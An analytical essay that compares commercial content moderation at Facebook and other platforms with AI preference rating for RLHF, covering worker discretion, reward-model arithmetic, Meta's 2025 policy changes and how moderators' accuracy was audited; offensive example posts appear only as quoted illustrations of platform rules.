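# Commercial content moderation as a precedent for rating AI outputs under a detailed policy

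## What moderators and AI raters do, and what discretion means

Commercial content moderation is the paid review of users' posts against a platform's rules, usually by workers supplied by contractors. The platform gives these workers an internal rulebook, longer and more detailed than its public rules, so that a large workforce will decide the same post in the same way. AI developers hire people for a job that looks similar. Preference raters compare two or more outputs of a model and judge which is better, often under the developer's guidelines, and the developer then trains the model on their judgments. In both jobs, a company writes down what it wants and pays other people to apply it to cases that it mostly won't review itself.

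Researchers have studied content moderators for longer than they have studied AI raters. If moderators still influence what stays up even under the most detailed rulebooks, do people who rate AI outputs under a detailed policy have similar influence?

Academic study of this work is fairly recent. Roberts (2014), in *Behind the Screen*, traced her project to a 2010 New York Times report on Caleris, a call centre in rural Iowa whose hourly staff screened uploads for large websites. At another firm in the same report, workers earning $8 to $12 an hour viewed pages of 300 images each and flagged anything obviously pornographic or violent, illegal in a particular country or unwelcome on a given site. Roberts interviewed moderators in several kinds of workplace. Most had low pay and status, and their employers kept the work secret to protect their brands. Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the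 Internet*, studied the companies and argued that no platform can do without moderation, though most play it down.

### From the queue to the audit

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the process in general terms, based on two years of talks with six companies, including Facebook and YouTube. A post typically goes live within seconds. It reaches a moderator only if a user reports it, usually by choosing from a list the rule it seems to break, or if it is flagged by a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Software then sorts the queue. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disclosed that it orders posts by how likely they are to break a rule, how fast people are sharing them and how severe the possible harm is.

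The moderator compares the post with the rulebook. Public rules may not be detailed enough to keep decisions consistent in less clear-cut cases, so some companies add definitions, exceptions and examples, sometimes for a single country, and may not publish them. The moderator then decides whether to remove the post or leave it up, and selects a reason. Removal can also lead to a temporary ban for the user. Hard cases may go to a more senior colleague, and the user can normally appeal. At large contractor sites, such as Facebook's in Phoenix, an auditor also judges a sample of each moderator's cases again, and the moderator's accuracy score is the share of those cases on which the two agree.

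It is harder for outsiders to see how a moderator gets from opening a post to choosing an action. Roberts, Wood and Eadon's *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* draws on interviews from late 2020 with nineteen members of the in-house team at a platform they call FanBase. One analyst described opening a spam report, looking at the links, using an administrator's view to check that the message matched the complaint, and running the link through a virus checker. If the link was malicious, she deleted it and banned the sender. A team lead said she first worked out whether a report concerned a user, a message, an image or an entire chat room, because that determined what she looked for. Established staff were expected to handle 500 reports a week, or one every five minutes or slightly less in a forty-hour week. FanBase was not a typical employer. Average pay on the team was $90,000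 a year, and anyone could ask colleagues for a second opinion, which was required before deleting a very large room.

Companies also use moderators' decisions to train classifiers, so a decision on one post can help determine what happens to others that no moderator sees. This is the closest parallel in moderation to how a preference rater's choices are used.

### From a choice to a reward model

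A preference rater sees a prompt, such as a user's question, with two answers from the model. The rater picks one using the developer's criterion or guideline, which may be to choose the more helpful answer, the less harmful one, or the one that best fits company policy. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses these choices. If several raters have judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for instance by majority. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, on the results so that it can score any output, and adjusts the original model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly.

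In a simple choice between two answers the rater never writes down a score. The developer has to recover scores from choices, which takes an assumption about how the two relate. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the common one, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Each answer has a hidden quality, and the gap between two qualities fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. For a prompt x and answers A and B,

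P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent. A lead of one point for A gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points about 88.

For each pair in training, the software computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, then adjusts the reward model slightly to raise that probability. Suppose A leads B by one point and the rater chose B. The current scores gave that choice a probability of 27 per cent, so the software makes a large correction, raising B's score and lowering A's. If the rater had chosen A, the correction would have been small. Over many pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices. Because the reward model computes scores from the text, it can also score answers that no rater has read.

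How the developer combines raters' choices matters. If seven raters in ten prefer A and the developer feeds in all ten choices, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.85 of a point. If the developer takes a majority vote first, the training data show only that A won, and the three dissenting choices are lost.

Buyl and colleagues object that this arithmetic doesn't record why a rater chose one answer over another. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One possible answer mentions a brain tumour and sends the user to a doctor at once. Another tells the user to relax and get enough sleep. A rater's preference depends on how they rank accuracy, referral to experts and the patient's peace of mind. If a guideline lists all three without an order, the ranking is left to the rater.

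### Weak discretion, strong discretion and routine

Moderators and raters have discretion when they can decide a case in more than one way, whether the rules grant that choice or merely fail to prevent it. The legal philosopher Dworkin (1967) distinguished weak from strong discretion in *The Model of Rules*. An official has weak discretion when applying a standard takes judgment, or when nobody will review the decision. An official has strong discretion only when no standard binds the decision.

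A moderator applying a rule against praise for terrorist groups has weak discretion when she decides whether a sarcastic caption counts as praise, because the rule binds her and is only difficult to apply. She also has weak discretion in the other sense if the post falls outside the audit sample and nobody appeals, because no one then reviews her decision. She would have strong discretion only if no standard covered the post and she were free to decide what to do with it.

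The FanBase team came close to having a free hand around the 2020 American election, when false claims of a stolen vote began to spread in right-wing chat rooms. The team had no settled policy on misinformation. They argued for an hour or two over whether to act against individuals or whole rooms, and how severely. According to one analyst, they reached no real conclusion and warned some users. They were not entirely free, though, because part of the argument was about whether they were enforcing their existing policies fairly.

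The limit of weak discretion depends on what counts as a standard. Dworkin counted principles as well as rules. Buyl and colleagues, comparing raters with judges, explain that principles have to be weighed against one another rather than applied in an all-or-nothing way. On that view, a rater torn between accuracy and reassurance is still obliged to weigh them correctly. This seems right if the developer's principles, taken together, favour one over the other. But if the developer never decided which should take priority and nothing else in the policy indicates it, it is hard to see what the rater could get wrong, and her discretion looks strong.

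In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers, welfare staff and others who deal with the public on a government's behalf. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the methods they invent to cope with pressure effectively become the policy. Longer rules do not prevent this. American welfare regulations were encyclopedic and always changing, and Lipsky thought such rules could become so long and contradictory that officials could apply them only selectively. Managers wanted results in line with the agency's aims, while staff needed to get through the caseload.

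One analyst at FanBase told Roberts and colleagues that a gore report took about two seconds, because a visceral reaction was good enough grounds to warn, delete or ban. Whatever the written rule on gore required, the analyst's working standard was close to whether the content made them recoil. This is one person's description of one type of content, but analysts who do this across hundreds of reports may decide more posts by gut reaction than by applying the written definition.

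Lipsky was writing about public officials, not private contractors. He distinguished these officials from lower-level workers in most organisations, and acknowledged that some public jobs, such as traffic duty, involve little discretion. Moderators rarely meet the people whose posts they judge, and preference raters judge text that no person wrote. Two of his reasons why discretion persists still apply to moderators and raters: some situations are too complicated for a programmed format, and some tasks call for sensitive observation. His third reason, that discretion supports workers' self-regard and clients' belief in the welfare state, applies much less well.

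### Four things a worker can add

Dworkin and Lipsky explain why workers have room for judgment. Workers can bring any of four quite different things to their decisions, and saying that they "shape outcomes" is vague without specifying which.

Moderators and raters read a case by deciding what a post or output means, so that they can apply a rule to it. Roberts and colleagues list linguistic and cultural competence, and quick recognition of symbols and latent meanings, among the skills moderators need. For example, a moderator may recognise a pair of digits as a neo-Nazi code, and a rater may notice that a helpful-looking piece of software would delete the user's files.

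Filling a gap means choosing what to do when the rules are missing, vague or in conflict. The FanBase argument over election claims was one example, and ranking accuracy against reassurance in a medical answer is another. Gaps can be quite ordinary. Ofcom found that moderators at the video-sharing platforms it regulated did not always have enough guidance on how to enforce the platforms' terms.

Workers depart from a rule when they decide against it, either on purpose or under time pressure. Lipsky's best example comes from American veterans' hospitals, which could treat people as outpatients only if they were expected to be admitted later. Doctors who thought this was bad medicine recorded other outpatients as pre-admission cases anyway. When the hospitals got a proper outpatient programme, the pre-admission list at one of them fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months, and 51 patients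 transferred directly to the new programme. A moderator who judges a long video by its first minute, when the rulebook requires watching all of it, also departs from the rule, but because of time pressure rather than disagreement with it.

Changing the rule means influencing what the rulebook will require in future. A FanBase specialist claimed that his team, not the company, made the rules there. The inconclusive argument about election claims became a first attempt at a company policy on misinformation.

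Moderators sometimes apply a decision the company has already made, adding no judgment of their own. In September 2016 Facebook removed "Napalm Girl", the 1972 photograph of a naked, burned child fleeing an attack in Vietnam, from a Norwegian journalist's post and then from the page of the newspaper *Aftenposten*. According to Gillespie, who draws on a Reuters report, Facebook's trainers had used this very photograph as an example of what to remove, despite its historical significance, because it showed a naked child in distress who had not consented to the picture. Much of the press treated the removal as thoughtless, but on this account the company had already decided how the rule applied to the photograph, and a moderator who left it up would have been departing from the rule. Facebook restored it after more than a week of critical coverage and protest, including from Norway's prime minister.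 Gillespie does not describe moderators as having any part in restoring it.

### Instrument or constituent

A worker who applies somebody else's policy can be regarded as an instrument, who carries out the policy author's judgment, or as a constituent, whose own judgment counts as an input to the result. Coyne asks what designers should do when they disagree with a rater. If raters merely extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, the designers can overrule them at will. If raters supply evidence, it would be irrational for the designers to ignore their judgments. If raters have authority, their choices give the designers a reason to act even if the designers remain unconvinced.

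The extension model matches the instrument view, and the authority model is the full form of the constituent view. The evidence model can fit either view. A rater who reports whether an answer is true is a well-informed instrument, but one whose opinion stands for part of a population is much closer to a constituent. Coyne adds that checking raters against the designers' own labels is a clear sign of the extension model. Scoring moderators on accuracy treats them in much the same way.

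Reading the case fits easily with the instrument view. A moderator who knows that a word is an insult in one city and a greeting in the next gives the policy author a fact that lets him apply his own rule as he intended. If she instead thinks the insult should stay up because its target is a government minister, she is giving her view of what people should be allowed to say, and the author could know everything she knows and still disagree. Filling a gap may be either, depending on whether she guesses what the author would want or decides what she thinks best. If she departs from the rule on purpose, she puts her judgment in place of his, but if she departs from it because she is rushed, she expresses no judgment. When she helps change the rule, she acts as a constituent if the author defers to her opinion, and as a source of evidence if he listens because she can tell him where the rule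 gives the wrong result.

The boundary between fact and view is not always clear. Lipsky mentions prison guards who wrote up inmates for "silent insolence", which meant something like a dirty look. A guard who saw the look as insolent had already condemned it. "Hateful" and "harmful" work in a similar way, so when moderators and raters apply these words, much of what seems to be a reading of the case may be a view about what to permit.

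A finding that moderators or raters shape outcomes doesn't settle whether anyone gave them the right to, or whether anyone should. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority simply by being a rater. For raters to have authority, they would need to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers would have to consent, at least implicitly. A contractor's workforce would not meet the first condition unless someone selected it to do so.

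A moderator records an action and a reason, and researchers can ask her about both. A rater may record only which output they prefer, so Buyl and colleagues had to estimate discretion statistically from datasets of such choices. A rater might make the same choice after reading a difficult prompt carefully, because of a private ranking of principles, or to finish the batch sooner. The choice changes the reward model's scores by the same amount in each case.

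## Facebook's internal rulebook

A company that wants its moderators to apply its policy rather than their own judgment can try to write rules so specific that moderators have little to decide. Facebook has tried to do this since 2009, and leaks, interviews and its own publications document the attempt unusually well.

### From one page to a code

Before 2009, Facebook's moderators worked from about a page of guidance. Dave Willner, who joined the moderation team that year, recalled in a 2016 interview that the page listed things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people", without explaining why. Charlotte Willner, who had started a year earlier, remembered most of her training as an instruction to take down any post that made her feel bad.

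Legal theorists would call that instruction a standard. A standard, such as "Don't drive too fast," states a purpose and leaves the person applying it to work out what meets that purpose. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, gives that person something specific to check. Because what is checked only roughly matches the purpose, the rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones.

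Dave Willner wrote most of the first full rulebook, which was roughly 15,000 words long. He and Jud Hoffman, a lawyer who managed Facebook's global policy, then turned it into working instructions for moderators. The public Community Standards came later and drew on these internal rules. By 2018 the internal document was over eighty pages long.

The test for a credible threat shows how Facebook turned a standard into a rule. Moderators can't observe whether a stranger means what he writes, so they checked whether the post gave a time, a place, a method and a specific target. If it had three of the four, Facebook treated the threat as credible. A version of the rules that leaked from the contractor oDesk in 2012 gave examples. Moderators had to escalate a post about stabbing a named woman at a fraternity party because it had a method, a target and a place. A post about blowing up the planet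 on New Year's Eve was not credible.

In May 2017 the Guardian published a larger leak of training materials. In Fortune, Morris (2017) highlighted the section on threats. Facebook told moderators that people often call for violence without meaning it, and that the main aim was to disrupt potential real-world harm. Posts it would leave up included "Little girl needs to keep to herself before daddy breaks her face" and a line of advice on how to break a woman's neck. The advice would have stayed up under the older test too, because it gives a method but no time, place or named target. A moderator who removed it because it was frightening would not have been following the rule.

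Facebook published its internal guidelines in April 2018. That December, the New York Times reported that an employee had given it more than 1,400 pages of rulebooks. According to the report, which Gruber (2018) quotes, several dozen employees met over breakfast every other Tuesday to settle the rules and sent them to moderators around the world. Facebook (2018) replied that its policies were public and that the breakfast meeting was a global forum that included human rights experts and former law enforcement officers. It said it had about 15,000 moderators working at more than 20 sites in over 50 languages.

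Moderators have always had to apply more than the public guidelines. In January 2025, Meta was still giving employees and contractors nonpublic guidelines with examples of what to allow, according to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*.

### The case for taking judgment out

Willner argued for rules because people disagree about what value words mean. If Facebook told forty college students to "delete all racist speech", he said, they would not agree about what was racist. Facebook's early moderators were mostly recent graduates in California, much like its early users, but the company opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and another in Hyderabad, with an outsourcing partner, in 2010. A global workforce would disagree about a word like "racist" more than forty similar students would.

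His solution was to write rules about things anyone could see. He explained that Facebook couldn't tell moderators to delete photos with ugly clothes in them and had to say "delete photos with orange hats in them" instead. He called this a form of technical writing. Sasha Rosse, who worked with him to train the first Hyderabad team, wanted instructions clear enough to teach the job to someone with no exposure to anything outside their village.

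The argument for specific rules is partly about fairness. If two people post the same sentence, it is hard to justify removing one copy because it went to a moderator in Hyderabad and leaving the other because it went to one in Dublin. Regional rules would not have solved the problem, in Willner's view, because Facebook has no "places", only people of different nationalities in shared forums. If a Greek user insults Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and a Turkish user reports it, it is unclear which country's rules should apply. Specific rules also let an auditor mark a decision right or wrong. Critics can challenge the written rules and the company can correct them, which is much easier than correcting the private intuitions of 15,000 moderators.

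In 2010 or 2011, Facebook gave a group of moderators in India a list of observable features that made a picture too sexual. The list ended with a more general instruction to take down anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Hoffman said that within a day or two the team was wrongly removing pictures of open-mouthed kissing. The moderators were following the general instruction, which relied on their own reactions.

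The removals were wrong only because Facebook's policy team thought such kissing acceptable. The Indian case supports the claim that an open standard lets moderators apply local values, but it can't show that the policy team's values are better. Willner and Hoffman both said they were aware of their American leaning towards free speech, and Willner admitted that Facebook's mission of connecting the world was not culturally neutral. The oDesk manual required moderators to escalate all attacks on Atatürk, as well as maps of Kurdistan and burning Turkish flags, so the single global code made some allowance for one country.

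Training might achieve some of what Facebook wanted from rules. The law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues gave people legal problems that contained irrelevant but politically charged facts. Judges largely agreed on the answers and lawyers agreed less, while law students and members of the public followed their politics. This suggests that training might also reduce bias in moderators, though judges have had far more training than moderators. Judges also apply standards as well as rules, so the experiments support training people at least as much as they support limiting their discretion.

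Facebook still wanted moderators to use judgment about each case, but to set aside their opinions of the rules. In its reply to the Times, it said it hired reviewers, its word for moderators, "for their language expertise and cultural context". Under the oDesk manual, a swastika broke the rules unless the caption or other relevant content suggested that the user was not promoting it, so moderators had to understand the caption.

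When a rule is wrong, every moderator who follows it repeats the mistake. One slide told moderators that any post degrading an entire religion broke Indian law and should be flagged for removal. The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun pointed out that Indian law prohibits blasphemy only in certain conditions, such as an intent to inflame violence, according to a Times passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech* (2018). A moderator who followed the slide carefully would have flagged lawful criticism of religion for removal. Another moderator told the Times that the rules had compelled him to leave up a post that might incite violence. "You feel like you killed someone by not acting," he said, in a passage that The Stream's *LEAKED* reproduces.

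### How a rule grows

Platforms add exceptions to specific rules when cases arise that the rules' writers didn't foresee. In 2007 YouTube removed a video of four men beating another man in a cell, under its ban on gratuitous violence. Journalists and protesters then explained that an Egyptian activist had posted it to expose police abuse. Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge of policy, restored the video, and her team wrote another exception. Facebook normally forbade praise of the Taliban, but in June 2018 it told moderators to allow such praise in posts that mentioned the group's decision to enter a ceasefire, according to emails reviewed by the Times and described in Jmore's *How Facebook Monitors Harmful Content* (2018).

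The rule on hatred of men and women changed in a similar way. In 2017 a spokesperson confirmed that "men are scum" was hate speech because Facebook protected all genders, as The Root's *Back on Their Bullshit* recounts. In January 2019 Facebook told moderators to take recent romantic upheaval into account when a post expressed hatred of a gender. In the example that Willison (2019) quotes from the journalist Casey Newton, "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" could now stay up, but "I hate all men" alone still came down.

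The rule was meant to catch contempt for a group, and moderators identified it by the wording, but people use the same wording when they are miserable. Before the update, a moderator who understood this had to remove a post she thought harmless or depart from the rule. Afterwards she could look for a breakup and, if she found one, leave the post up without breaking the rule.

It also leaves unclear how long a breakup counts as recent, and whether the user must mention it in the post or the moderator can rely on what she sees elsewhere on the profile. Divorce presumably counts as romantic upheaval, but an assault by a partner, which is a better reason for anger, may not. A man who writes that his girlfriend left him and he hates all women seems to qualify too, and a moderator who sees only one post can't know whether he writes the same thing every week. Users can also invent breakups. Hoffman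 described this problem with an earlier bullying rule. Facebook couldn't see the history between two people, so it removed a post if a private individual said it was about them and they didn't like it. He was positive that people were gaming the rule.

Facebook could answer each of these questions by adding a rule. That would remove some discretion, but someone would still have to decide exactly where the new rule and its exceptions apply. Moderators also have to know which version of the rulebook is in force, which can be difficult. In 2018, Facebook acknowledged that an outdated training deck on a banned group had been in circulation in Myanmar.

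### Detailed rules as a choice

Other companies leave more to judgment. Caplan, in *Content or Context Moderation?*, interviewed staff at ten major platforms and distinguished three ways of organising the work. At artisanal companies such as Vimeo, Medium and Patreon, small in-house teams review posts by hand, and policy and enforcement staff tend to work in the same space. Community-reliant platforms such as Reddit and Wikimedia have a small policy team and a large body of volunteers, who set many of the norms in their own parts of the site. Industrial companies such as Facebook and Google turn their rules into operating procedures, rely heavily on automation and separate policy from enforcement. Caplan found that each arrangement trades attention to context against consistency differently.

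FanBase, the platform where staff argued for an hour or two over election claims, was close to the artisanal kind. Its analysts could settle a hard case by talking to whoever made the policy, because they were often the same people. A contractor's employee in Hyderabad can't do that with an office in California and has to rely on the rulebook instead. A developer that writes guidelines at headquarters and sends them to a contractor's raters is separated from those raters in the same way.

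YouTube moved from general standards to detailed rules as it grew. In mid-2006 a team of ten had a one-page list of things to remove. By 2011 users were uploading 48 hours of video every minute, up from 20 two years before. YouTube had by then outsourced moderation, and a regularly revised booklet of rules and exceptions had largely replaced the older standards. According to an article in the technology magazine Logic, a platform of this size has no true edge cases, only more and less frequent ones, "all of which happen all the time". A strange case that a small team might see once and discuss may come up hundreds of times on a large platform, which makes it worth writing a rule.

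Facebook needed a long code because it was very large, had a single set of rules for everybody, and relied on a workforce that had no part in writing them. Size alone doesn't force a company to write such a code, since Reddit and Wikimedia are also very large but let their communities have different rules.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them its hateful conduct policy. Joel Kaplan, its new head of global affairs, gave complexity as one reason. In a post quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), he wrote that Meta had built systems that were "increasingly complicated for us to enforce" and had been removing too much as a result. Willner had argued nearly the opposite, that detailed rules would make enforcement consistent.

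Moderators still received detailed instructions after the change. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) described training material that explained the new policy using hypothetical posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". The new policy allowed statements of contempt and dislike, including those beginning "I hate". This made the breakup exception unnecessary, since "I hate all men" was now allowed without it.

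Some of the new distinctions were finer than the old ones. Moderators had to allow "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up", because the second claimed that a group causes sickness. They also had to allow "Japanese are all Yakuza" but remove "Black people are all drug dealers". A moderator probably couldn't work out the second pair from the new permission for sweeping statements about a group's behaviour, and would have to remember the answers or guess. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that "drawing lines around content moderation was always a political enterprise" and that the new rules were no more neutral than the old.

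One answer in the material wrongly allowed a slur against a transgender person beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published it, a Meta spokesman said that the company had meant it as an example of what to remove. He corrected only that example, though the same material allowed a similar attack beneath a photo of high school students. A moderator could hardly have detected the mistake from the text. Following the instruction now meant going against its author's judgment, and a moderator who only applies the rules has no way to choose between the two.

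### Did outcomes follow the rules?

The January change looks like a natural test of the instrument view. If the workforce stays the same and the rules change, moderators who merely carry out the policy should start leaving up posts they used to remove. Ideally, someone would give the same moderators the same posts under both rulebooks, but Meta's published figures are totals that combine the decisions of people and software.

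Meta's takedowns of hateful conduct fell by 54 per cent, from 7.4 million pieces in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. That fall was expected, but action on bullying and harassment also fell by 35 per cent, from 7.9 million pieces to 5.1 million. The leaked material was about hate speech, and new rules on hate speech can't easily explain the fall in action on bullying and harassment.

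Automation probably explains much of it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before removal. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report a post first. It had also begun using large language models to take posts out of review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule.

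Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* indicates how large this change was, citing a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. Automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Moderators can only remove posts that reach them, so removals could have halved even if every moderator had kept making decisions exactly as before. The workforce also changed somewhat. Meta said it would move moderation teams from California to Texas, though Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* points out that it had always had some there.

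Meta's figures on mistakes seem more promising. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It later reported halving the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent. A removal counts as a mistake if the post didn't break the policy. Removing "I hate all men" was correct in December but a mistake by February, so if moderators had kept to the old rules out of habit or conviction, the number of mistakes should have risen, but it fell.

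That gives the instrument view some support, but the number of wrong removals also falls whenever Meta removes less. If a company makes 1,000 removals and 150 are wrong, halving its removals at the same error rate leaves 75 wrong, with no gain in accuracy. SMEX, a digital rights group, makes this objection to Meta's claim. The better measure is precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91 per cent for Facebook and 92 per cent for Instagram by mid-2026. This is a modest improvement on the 80 to 90 per cent implied for December 2024, and the figures don't separate removals by moderators from removals by software.

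Precision also leaves out the harmful posts that stay up. The Center for Countering Digital Hate collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress and classified them using language models, with an accuracy of about 79 per cent. The raw counts of harmful comments rose steeply, but Meta had also begun recommending more political content, and the total number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Dividing the counts that Ynet reports by those totals shows a different trend.

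| Type of comment | Six months before | Six months after | Rate per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8, then 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31, then 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71, then 71 |

Hate and threats per comment both rose by about 70 per cent. Meta had relaxed its rules on hate, but nothing in the leaked material, as The Intercept describes it, permits death threats. Weaker detection or angrier users would explain both increases, so the rise in hate is poor evidence that moderators were applying the relaxed rules. Meta disputed the report's conclusions and said that the prevalence of hate speech had been stable throughout 2025.

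Prevalence is Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules, and it depends on how reviewers label samples of content. In the last quarter of 2025, measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and review workflows, which affected the labelling. Meta did not attribute it to a change in the nudity rules. The retrained reviewers may have been following those rules more faithfully, but if so, the written rules alone had not been enough to produce the same labels.

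## How accuracy was scored at Facebook's Phoenix site

Meta's published totals combine decisions by moderators and software, so they can't be used to measure how closely moderators follow the rulebook. Facebook's contractors had an accuracy figure for moderators alone. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes how the contractor Cognizant calculated it in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram.

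Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees for The Verge, a technology news site. All had signed non-disclosure agreements, and he gave them pseudonyms. People who break such an agreement to talk to a reporter may well be unhappier than their colleagues, and a Facebook spokeswoman said that their stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. Facebook also arranged for Newton to meet five volunteers, who said, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported. Neither group is a good guide to morale across the site. But scoring was a routine procedure that affected every moderator, and a dozen employees can describe it reliably even if they aren't typical.

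### From 1,500 decisions to one score

Newton followed a moderator he called Miguel through a shift. Miguel spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day. He decided whether each post broke the rules and, if it did, selected which one. If he rightly removed a post but selected the wrong rule, the decision still counted against him.

Each week, Facebook picked 50 or 60 of one moderator's 1,500 or so decisions at random. A second Cognizant employee, called a QA (quality assurance), judged those posts again, and full-time Facebook employees then checked some of the QA's decisions. The accuracy score combined the two rounds, though Newton doesn't give the formula. Facebook set a target of 95 per cent and told its contractors to put accuracy above everything else. Cognizant never met the target for long. The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and stood at about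 92 when Newton published.

Individual moderators also had to meet the target. Those who scored below 95 could lose their jobs after coaching and a remedial programme. Three former moderators said the programme was often a pretext for getting rid of people.

The quality assurance (QA) worker who marked Miguel's work earned $1 an hour more than he did. Facebook's policy team wrote the rules, but in most audited cases another contractor decided whether Miguel had applied them correctly.

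About 96 per cent of Miguel's decisions went unaudited, which gave him weak discretion over them. But he couldn't tell in advance which posts Facebook would pick, so to protect his score he had to treat every post as one a QA might check.

### Which version of the rules

To agree with the QA, Miguel first had to know which guidance the QA would use, and Newton lists four sources. The first was Facebook's guidelines, which had a public version and a longer internal one. A document called "Known Questions" added 15,000 words of commentary on difficult points, about the length of Dave Willner's first rulebook, and moderators had to cross-reference it daily until Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines in 2018. Moderators also consulted one another. After a mass shooting, for example, they tried to agree on whether a graphic image should be removed or left up and marked as disturbing.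 Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers walked the floor to correct them.

Official policy changes typically came every other Wednesday, but managers also posted guidance almost every day on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. Workplace ranked posts by engagement, so they appeared out of chronological order. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever post they saw. Six current and former employees told Newton that an outdated post at the top of the feed had led them to make mistakes.

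Those mistakes lowered their scores. The moderators had made them by following a manager's instruction that another manager had since replaced, not by misreading the video or deciding against the rule. The accuracy score therefore depended partly on how well Facebook and Cognizant distributed their instructions.

When the guidance had a gap, Miguel could raise his hand and ask a "subject matter expert", a contractor who was supposed to know the policies better. Asking took time, and although he had no quota, managers asked him to explain himself if his daily count fell into the 200s. Cognizant's managers discouraged moderators from sending questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client.

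Cognizant therefore made some policy itself. The community standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation. According to three former moderators, a team leader announced that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the choked person's skin. Willner had wanted rules like this, about things anyone could see, but he had expected Facebook to write them. If the QAs in Phoenix adopted the team leader's rule, moderators who followed it would be scored as accurate. Facebook's policy team might not learn that the rule existed unless a Facebook employee checked such a case.

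### Getting the point back

Moderators who thought a QA had marked them wrongly could appeal to the QA. They called a successful appeal "getting the point back", and since they could lose their jobs over a few points a week, they had good reason to appeal every time. Cognizant later made appealing harder by requiring a subject matter expert to approve the appeal first.

Officially, moderators could not lobby QAs in person, but two former QAs said it happened regularly. One of them, whom Newton calls Randy, said that five or six times in a year someone tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling. Moderators waited by his car and threatened to beat him up, in one case over whether a picture showed a full areola. He began carrying a concealed gun to work. Moderators who had lost too many points could appeal to Facebook for a final decision, but the backlog was sometimes so long that Cognizant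 fired them before Facebook replied.

In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's Stern business school, Barrett (2020) also found that disputes with quality reviewers took up moderators' time and attention. He cited this in arguing that platforms should stop outsourcing moderation.

A moderator has no reason to appeal when a QA agrees with them, so appeals can correct a QA who wrongly disagrees with a moderator but not one who wrongly agrees. More appeals therefore raise the score even if the undisputed decisions are no better than before.

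### What 55 audits can show

With so few audits, luck has a large effect on one moderator's weekly score. Suppose that he has a fixed chance p of agreeing with the auditor on any post, and that Facebook selects n posts. If each post is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k disagreements is

P(k disagreements) = C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k posts out of n.

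In a week with 55 audits, the middle of Newton's range, a moderator with two disagreements scores 53 out of 55, or 96.4 per cent, which meets the target. A third disagreement lowers the score to 94.5 per cent, which misses it. A moderator whose true rate of agreement with auditors is 95 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of no disagreements, 17 per cent of one and 24 per cent of two. Before rounding, these chances add up to about 48 per cent, so the moderator scores below the target in about 52 per cent of weeks.

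| True rate of agreement | Weeks with a score below 95% | Chance of at least one such week in four |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | over 99% |
| 95% | 52% | 95% |
| 98% | 10% | 34% |
| 99% | 2% | 7% |

To be reasonably sure of meeting the official target each week, a moderator had to agree with auditors far more often than it required. Averaging scores over several months would make it easy to tell a moderator who agreed 90 per cent of the time from one who agreed 98 per cent, but a moderator at exactly 95 would still fall below the target about half the time. How much this mattered depends on how many weeks below target Cognizant tolerated, which Newton doesn't report.

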